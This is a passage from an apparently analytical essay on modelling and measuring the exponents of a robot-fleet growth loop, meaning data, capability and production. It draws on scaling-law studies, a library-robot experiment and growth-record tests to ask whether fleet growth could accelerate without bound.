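The hundredfold column matches the room for growth that Erdil and Besiroglu find in built-up land. Over a hundredfold expansion, a loop needs an n of about 1.5 for its growth rate to rise tenfold. The loop with own returns of m = 0.6, a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 1 has an n of only 1.07. It satisfies the condition for a blowup, but its growth rate would rise by a factor of 1.4 over the same expansion, from 50% to 68% a year. Changes in prices or interest rates could easily hide an increase of that size.

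Ceballos-Lira and colleagues apply Osgood's test to a physical system with the same feature. Under a standard engineering law, a crack in metal grows at a speed proportional to a power of its own length, so its length in the equation can become infinite at a finite date. On an aircraft wing, the crack always reaches the far edge before then, and maintenance planners need to know when that will happen. A planner preparing for robots would similarly want to know when the fleet will approach its ceiling and how fast it will be growing by then.

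Limits on speed usually reduce the acceleration further. Suppose the fleet of 100,000 has n = 1.2, a ceiling of ten billion, and cycle times that limit its growth to 150% a year.

| Year | Fleet | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 100% |
| 6.7 | 24 million | 150% |
| 8 | 177 million | 147% |
| 10 | 2.7 billion | 110% |
| 12 | 8.8 billion | 18% |
| 14 | 9.9 billion | 1% |

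The fleet follows the hyperbola for less than seven years, until its growth rate has tripled. It then grows almost exponentially for two or three years before it starts to level off. Someone who looked only at the growth rates of years seven to nine would see ordinary, though exceptionally fast, exponential growth.

A loop with an exponent just below the threshold of 1 can grow much like one just above it. Three fleets of 100,000 robots that start with the same growth rate of 50% a year, but have exponents of 1.05, 1 and 0.95, reach ten billion robots after about 18, 23 and 31 years. Only the fleet with an exponent of 1.05 would blow up if nothing limited its size, and at ten billion it is still more than 22 years from its blow-up time, t*. The fleet with an exponent of 0.95 could never blow up, and its growth rate has fallen to 28% by the time it reaches ten billion, yet it has grown 100,000-fold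 in about 31 years.

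## Estimating the exponents from evidence

The exponents in the examples so far are illustrative. Measuring one requires changing the input to a single link, holding the rest of the loop fixed and recording how much the output changes. Robot companies seldom do this, because they enlarge the fleet, rewrite the software and redesign the hardware all at once. Researchers have made the most progress on b, but much of that research measures how well a model predicts a robot's next movement rather than how much work the robot gets done.

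### Data flow against fleet size

If data is measured in hours, *a* equals 1 by definition, since twice as many robots log twice as many hours. The exponent that matters describes how much the robots learn from the extra hours, and a company could estimate it from logs it already has.

Suppose it has a year of records from 1,000 robots, and its engineers train the same software many times on different parts of them. Some runs use all twelve months but only 100 or 300 of the robots. Others use all the robots but only one month or four. For a fleet of constant size F that works for a time T, the model with falling novelty gives

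C ∝ F^(ab/(1+v)) × T^(b/(1+v))

Dividing the exponent for robots by the exponent for months therefore gives a. If doubling the months raises capability by 19% and doubling the robots raises it by 13%, the two exponents are 0.25 and 0.175, and a is 0.7. The engineers don't need to define useful data. The choice of capability scale doesn't affect a either, because measuring C² instead of C doubles both exponents. The runs don't determine b and v separately, but the loop's behavior depends on them only through b/(1+v).

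No source reviewed here reports such an experiment. Praxis Currents' *Moneyball for Physical AI*, an essay on the economics of robot data, gives a reason to think a would be low. Companies can currently deploy robots only where the work hardly varies, so the records are nearly duplicates. In the essay's model, early failures are informative, but as engineers fix them the useful data approaches a ceiling in proportion to 1 − e^(−n/N), where n is the number of attempts and N is a constant for the task. After N attempts the site has supplied 63% of all the new data it ever will, and after 3N attempts 95%. A ceiling is worse for the loop than any finite novelty exponent v, because with a finite v the useful stock keeps growing.

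The support for this comes from language models. One web dataset contained a single sentence more than 60,000 times, and removing duplicates improved the models trained on it. In another experiment, repeating 0.1% of the training text a hundred times made a model with 800 million parameters perform like one half its size. Data from a robot that repeats one motion all day would probably have a similar effect, but these results don't give a value for a. Praxis Currents also makes an exception for driving, where conditions vary naturally, and for sites whose conditions keep changing.

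The exponent *a* probably depends on how a company expands. Amazon's million robots work in a little over 300 buildings. Adding more robots to the same buildings might add almost no new information about floors, lighting and layouts, while putting the same number in new buildings could keep *a* near 1. A company could check this with little effort before training anything. Praxis Currents suggests running several models on the incoming records and counting how often they disagree about what to do, as a rough sign that a record contains something new.

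### Performance against data

The company Generalist AI has published one of the larger studies of b. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes training on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company pretrained models on different amounts of this data, then trained them further for particular sets of tasks, such as handling clothes. The error in predicting the next action fell with the number of recorded trajectories along a smooth curve, which *Training power laws translate to robotics* describes as a power law. Generalist AI uses the curve to estimate how much more data a customer's task would need to reach a given level.

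The exponent of such a curve differs from the b of the robot loop. A robot that folds a shirt has to get many steps right in a row, so a small chance of error at each step becomes a large chance of failure overall. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any wrong step ruins it, and the error per step falls as D^(−0.25).

| Data stock | Error per step | Success on the whole task | b measured on success |
|---|---|---|---|
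| 1 | 2% | 13% | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1% | 37% | 0.25 |
| 256 | 0.5% | 61% | 0.13 |
| 160,000 | 0.1% | 90% | 0.03 |

The error follows the same law throughout, but the exponent for success falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.025 at the end. So a laboratory that tests robots at 13% success and a factory that runs them at 90% would report very different values of b for the same learning curve.

Errors also have a floor. Praxis Currents writes the loss as a constant floor plus a term that falls as a power of the data, and the floor can distort the fit. Suppose both parts start at 1 and the falling part shrinks as D^(−0.5). A hundred times as much data then cuts the total from 2 to 1.1, and a straight line through those two totals on a log-log plot gives an exponent of 0.13. Which exponent to use in the loop depends on the cause of the floor. If the floor comes from people folding shirts in several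 equally good ways, the robot's "errors" there are harmless and 0.5 is the better guide. If it exists because the camera images don't show the fabric well enough, the robot really will fail that often, and more data of the same kind won't help.

Model size also affects b. *Training power laws translate to robotics* reports that GEN-0 models with fewer than 7 billion parameters stopped absorbing new data, while larger ones kept improving. An experiment with a small model could therefore give a b near zero that reflects the model's size more than the value of the data. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* found the same types of power law in imitation learning as in language modelling, but the coefficients depended heavily on the task, the architecture and the tokenizer (the component that cuts the input into units). An exponent measured on one company's system is not a reliable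 estimate for another's.

### Hours, places and bodies

The unit on a scaling law's horizontal axis also determines whether a growing fleet moves along that axis. Generalist AI counts trajectories, which is equivalent to counting hours as long as the average trajectory length stays the same.

Some scaling laws measure data in units that a larger fleet does not supply. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (Ai et al.) trained a separate walking controller for each of about 1,000 computer-generated robot bodies, with two, four or six legs, and then distilled these into a single controller. The more bodies were included, the better the combined controller worked on bodies it had not been trained on, including real robots. That is useful for a company planning its next model, but a million identical robots add only one body. For this kind of data, the exponent from fleet size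 to data flow is therefore close to zero, however quickly performance improves with the number of bodies.

The same applies to any law stated in numbers of environments. If performance rises with the square root of the number of different homes a robot has worked in, then b is 0.5 when data is measured in homes, and a is the exponent from robots to homes. For household robots sold one to a family, a would be about 1. For warehouse robots, a would depend on how many new warehouses the company builds as it adds robots. The product of a and b is meaningless unless both exponents use the same measure of data.

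### A data point that gives three exponents

Five months after GEN-0, Generalist AI released GEN-1. The Robot Report says the company claims an average success rate of 99% on tasks where previous models achieved 64%, at roughly three times the speed of current approaches and with only one hour of robot data for each result. According to Generalist AI's *GEN-1*, the pretraining data had grown to half a million hours.

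The two releases don't show how much of the improvement came from extra data, because the engineers' work arrived at the same time. Generalist AI says GEN-1 follows a full redesign of its models and that it trained them from scratch. Attributing the whole improvement to the 1.85-fold growth in data would give a b of 0.7 using the success rate, 5.8 using the reciprocal of the error, which fell from 36% to 1%, and 2.5 using successful tasks per hour, which counts the extra speed. Any of these values would make the loop look very strong. The "previous models" at 64% may not be GEN-0 either.

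### One turn of the loop in a library

The library robot of Grannen and colleagues provides something closer to a measurement of the loop itself, because it gathered its own data while doing a useful job. It worked four hours a day for ten days and scanned 2,103 shelves, which librarians estimated would have taken them 18.7 hours. Retraining took between one and seven hours on a single processor, depending on the number of images. As described earlier, the model's accuracy on the library's books more than doubled. Its accuracy in reading other difficult images also rose, by about 22 percentage points to 46.6% on English text and by about 7 points to 38.0% on Chinese text.

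This is evidence that a robot can collect data that improves a model without people labelling anything. We can't use it to estimate exponents for the other links, because an exponent is a slope and estimating a slope requires variation. There was only one robot throughout, so we don't know what a second would have added. The library also bought no robots in response, so the evidence doesn't help us estimate c.

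Even b is hard to estimate, because the experiment does not show how many library images the model's earlier training on other data was worth. That training had already given the model an accuracy of 32.4%, and most of the later gains came from the first 1,352 images. If the earlier training was worth 100 library images, the data stock grew from 100 to 1,452 while accuracy rose 2.2-fold, so b is about 0.3. If it was worth 1,000 images, b is about 0.9.

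It is easier to estimate b after the first 1,352 images, because the starting stock matters less. The dataset then grew another 3.7-fold while accuracy stayed roughly level. If b had been 0.1, the model would have read about six more of the 71 test images correctly, which is near the smallest change a test of that size could reliably detect. So b for this task had fallen to between zero and about 0.1 within a few hours of data collection.

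Another difficulty is that the estimate of b depends on which capability is measured. The daily log records 26 times when people had to put the robot back in the middle of an aisle, each taking less than five minutes. Six were in the first five days and 20 in the last five, including 12 on one day when the shelves were unusually short. Judged by interventions, the robot got no better. Retraining improved how it read book spines, but its steering relied on fixed rules applied to laser measurements. A customer paying for scanned shelves might care more about the steering, and would then estimate b at zero.

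### Production against capability

Estimating the exponent c requires a change in capability while other conditions stay the same. A company could create one by sending a software update to a randomly chosen half of its sites, then comparing later orders from the two halves. If the update lets robots complete 10% more tasks an hour, and the updated sites order 15% more robots than the others, c is about 1.5 over that range. The company would need to keep prices fixed and count orders rather than deliveries, because a factory with a long backlog delivers the same number of robots regardless of demand. The comparison would also miss new customers who hear about the improvement, so it might understate c.

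Most of the available records are yearly totals, which are much weaker evidence. Suppose capability rises by 10% a year while production rises by 20% because batteries are getting cheaper. Regressing log production on log capability gives a c of 1.9, even if buyers ignore capability. Jafari and colleagues recommend a standard remedy, an instrument, which is a third variable that moves the input but has no other connection with the output. The random choice of sites in the example is an instrument. Few historical series contain one as clean.

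A measured c would also hold only near the point of measurement. Praxis Currents uses a common rule of thumb that a robot starts work at 95% success and becomes profitable at 99.5%. Below 99.5%, its owner loses money on every robot, and a somewhat better robot only reduces the loss, so orders barely respond. Near break-even, a small improvement could open a whole market, and c would be very large for a while. If errors fall as D^(−0.5), getting from 95% to 99.5% takes 100 times as much data. If they fall as D^(−0.25), it takes 10,000 times as much. If they fall as D^(−0.5) toward a floor of 0.4%, it takes about 2,100 times as much. Until the robots break even, someone has to pay for them with money from outside the loop, and an analyst would measure a c near zero just before it became large.

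### The fleet's share in making robots

If robots contribute to m through their work in factories, a manufacturer's own accounts will understate it, because much of the robot work happens at its suppliers. Let r be the share of a robot's cost that pays for the work of other robots, and q the share that pays for parts and materials. If every supplier has the same cost structure, the total share is

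r + qr + q²r + … = r/(1 − q)

With r at 10% and q at 60%, robots account for 25% of the cost, two and a half times their share in the last factory's accounts. Real suppliers differ, so a proper estimate would use the tables that statistical offices publish on what each industry buys from the others. These tables mostly record machinery as a whole, so robots would have to be separated out.

If the fleet contributes through its earnings instead, the quantity to measure is ε, the response of demand to the price of robot work. Since m = 1 − 1/ε, an ε of 3 gives an m of 0.67 and an ε of 10 gives 0.9. A company could estimate ε by charging different prices in similar cities, but no source reviewed here gives such an estimate for robot work. Any ε from 3 to 10 is plausible for a new product competing with human labour, and across that range alone the b needed for a blowup falls from 0.33 to 0.1.

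### Reading the exponent off a growth record

All this effort might be unnecessary if the growth of the system already revealed its exponent. For a single stock, taking logarithms of x' = k x^n gives

log x' = log k + n log x

so a plot of log growth against log size is a straight line with slope n. Jafari and colleagues propose this as a test for AI capability. They fit the slope over a moving window, allow for errors that persist from one observation to the next, and treat a slope significantly above one as evidence of a runaway, provided that power, bandwidth and other physical limits are not yet holding growth back.

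The formula for the number of observations shows how demanding the test is. Suppose the true exponent is 1.2 and each measurement of growth is off by about 20%. An analyst then needs about 155 independent observations while the stock doubles to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% level, that n exceeds one. The stock in the running example doubles in 1.3 years, so the analyst needs an observation every three days. Over a tenfold expansion, which takes 3.7 years, 14 observations are enough. If the true exponent is 1.05, the analyst needs about 220 over the tenfold expansion.

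A more basic problem is the scale. Jafari and colleagues state that the slope stays the same if one multiplies the capability measure by a positive number, adds a constant to it, or rescales the underlying losses in any way that preserves their order. Multiplying is indeed harmless. Adding a constant is not. If I is the original measure and J = I + h, then J grows by exactly as much as I each year, but the same growth is a different percentage of J. The slope becomes

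n × (1 + h/I)

Under plain exponential growth (n = 1), when I is 100, adding 100 to the scale gives a slope of 2, and subtracting 50 gives 0.5. The correction becomes negligible as I becomes very large, so the claim holds in the limit. The broader claim, that growth to infinity in finite time on one such scale implies the same on the other, is also right. But the test uses slopes at finite sizes, where the choice of zero can determine the answer.

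Benchmark scores have no natural zero, so Jafari and colleagues measure capability as the logarithm of how far losses have fallen and set it to zero at a chosen reference date. This makes results comparable, but also dependent on the date. Suppose the reciprocal of the loss follows the hyperbola with n = 1.2 and reaches infinity in ten years. On the logarithmic scale, the slope starts at zero and passes one only when the reciprocal has grown 148-fold, after 6.3 years, so the test would show nothing unusual for most of the run-up. They also suggest repeating the analysis on two separate sets of benchmarks and checking that the slopes agree. This is good practice, but if both sets start from zero on the same date, both slopes can be wrong in the same way.

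Robots and robot-hours have a natural zero, so the test makes more sense for F than for C. But even for F, it measures the exponent n only on the limiting path. Suppose a company built robots for years before it started to keep their data, and its loop has a = 1 and bc = 0.5, so it can never blow up. The fleet grows at 30% a year, and the archive holds one year of the fleet's work at its current size, so the archive grows at 100% a year. Production then grows at half that rate, 50% a year, and the slope is 50/30, or 1.67. Once the archive has caught up, the slope settles at 0.67. Many robot makers have begun recording data seriously only in the past few years, so an analyst should expect to find temporary slopes above one among them, whatever their exponents are.

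A slope that is not significantly above one proves little either, since that is the likely result from a dozen noisy observations even when n is 1.2. Jafari and colleagues therefore certify a system as safe only if an upper bound on its growth also satisfies Osgood's condition. By their own theorem, such a bound rules out a blowup whatever the slope is, so the certificate depends entirely on the bound. But they estimate part of the bound, the function Φ, from the observed range and have to assume that it keeps the same form beyond it.

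### What a finite record can show

Ord argues that better data can't remove this last difficulty. Osgood's test depends on the growth law at every size, but a record covers only some sizes. For any record, one can write down a growth law that fits it perfectly and later blows up, and another that fits equally well and never does. So without strong assumptions about the form of the law, measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out a blowup.

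Ord still counts a measured slope as some evidence, for a blowup if it is above one and against if it is below. He would also consider whether the slope is rising or falling, and how far and how fast the time per cycle can shrink. A company can record its time per cycle. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI laboratories to report theirs, and a robot maker could track its own by noting when each batch of data closed, when the software trained on it went out, and when the next hardware arrived.

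A record of past growth is much more informative about the near future than about whether growth will reach infinity. If a fleet is growing at 50% a year and the exponent stays the same for a while, the times to the next few doublings are as follows.

| n | Next doubling | Next three doublings | Next ten doublings | Blowup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.5 years | 5.2 years | 30 years | never |
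| 1 | 1.4 years | 4.2 years | 14 years | never |
| 1.2 | 1.3 years | 3.4 years | 7.5 years | 10 years |
| 1.4 | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 4.7 years | 5 years |

A planner who does not know which row is correct can still predict the next doubling to within about two months from the present growth rate alone. For an eightfold increase, the rows' predicted times differ by almost a factor of two, which is still close enough to decide whether to build a factory. For a thousandfold increase, they differ by a factor of six. The practical use of a growth record is therefore to forecast two or three doublings, compare the forecast with what happens, and update. Each doubling that arrives early or late also provides evidence about n, but a single one provides very little, because the top and bottom rows differ by only three or four months.

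### No estimate of the whole loop

No source reviewed here estimates every link for robots. Farboodi and colleagues model the full loop but assume its exponents, and Zaccone and colleagues fit curves to a forecast of total robot numbers without separating the links. For chips and AI software, by contrast, economists can work from long records of research effort and results.

On the data side, *The Robot Data Factory* (Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete design. The team has built three training grounds at a university in Abu Dhabi, for household work, for marine and outdoor work, and for inspecting energy infrastructure. Robots attempt fixed missions while external sensors record what happens. These records are used to train better models, and the robots repeat the same missions with the improved models. Estimating b requires fixed missions, so that the task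 stays the same while the data grow. Haddadin and colleagues also point out that a failed attempt can be valuable data if the sensors capture why it failed, which raw success counts would miss.

The paper describes the system and works out its storage and computing needs. Its curves of improving performance are schematic, and it leaves controlled tests of the learning gains to later work. The design has no link from better robots to more robots, so even complete results would allow estimates of a and b but not of c or m.

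### A map of b and m

With a = 1, c = 1 and v = 0, the condition for a blowup becomes b > 1 − m. The table gives the years until the blowup for a fleet growing at 50% a year on its limiting path.

| m | b = 0.05 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 22 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | never | never (exponential) | 24 | 13 | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | never | never | never (exponential) | 26 | 10 |
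| 0.6 | never | never | never | never | 30 |
| 0.4 | never | never | never | never | never |

If a fleet contributes only its labour, c equals m rather than 1, and the threshold for b rises to 1/m − 1. The threshold is then 0.25 instead of 0.2 when m is 0.8, and 0.67 instead of 0.4 when m is 0.6.

Since c = 1 means that production is proportional to capability, b has to be measured on something close to useful work per robot-hour. That excludes the prediction-error laws until someone converts them. The library result roughly qualifies if correctly read images count as the work. Its first hour and a half gives a b of 0.3 or more, depending on what the model's earlier training was worth. The remaining hours give a b between 0 and 0.1, where a blowup requires an m above 0.9. The estimate of b for one robot on one task thus moved across most of the map in a single deployment. GEN-1's apparent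 b of 2.5 is far off the map's right-hand edge, but it mixes the effects of data and redesign, so it can't count as a measurement of b.

Theory offers a rough guide to which exponents might be typical. Praxis Currents cites work on neural networks in which, for smooth tasks, the exponent for the loss is about four divided by the intrinsic dimension of the data (the number of independent ways the data vary). If useful work rose in proportion to the reciprocal of the loss, which is optimistic, an m of 0.8 would require an intrinsic dimension below 20, and an m of 0.9 one below 40. A bolted-down arm that packs identical boxes might easily meet these limits. But the same essay argues that robots learn simple, low-dimensional tasks quickly and learn little from them that transfers to other work, so the high exponent would apply to a small market. A robot that works in any home faces far more variation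 and so has a lower b.

The errors in b and m also add up. Suppose careful experiments put b at 0.3 and m at 0.8, each with a standard error of 0.1. The sum is then 1.1 with a standard error of 0.14, so the chance that the loop is above the threshold is about 76%. Being 95% sure would require standard errors of about 0.04 for both. Measuring b that precisely would take far more than 71 test images, and measuring m that precisely would take price experiments that no robot company has reason to publish.
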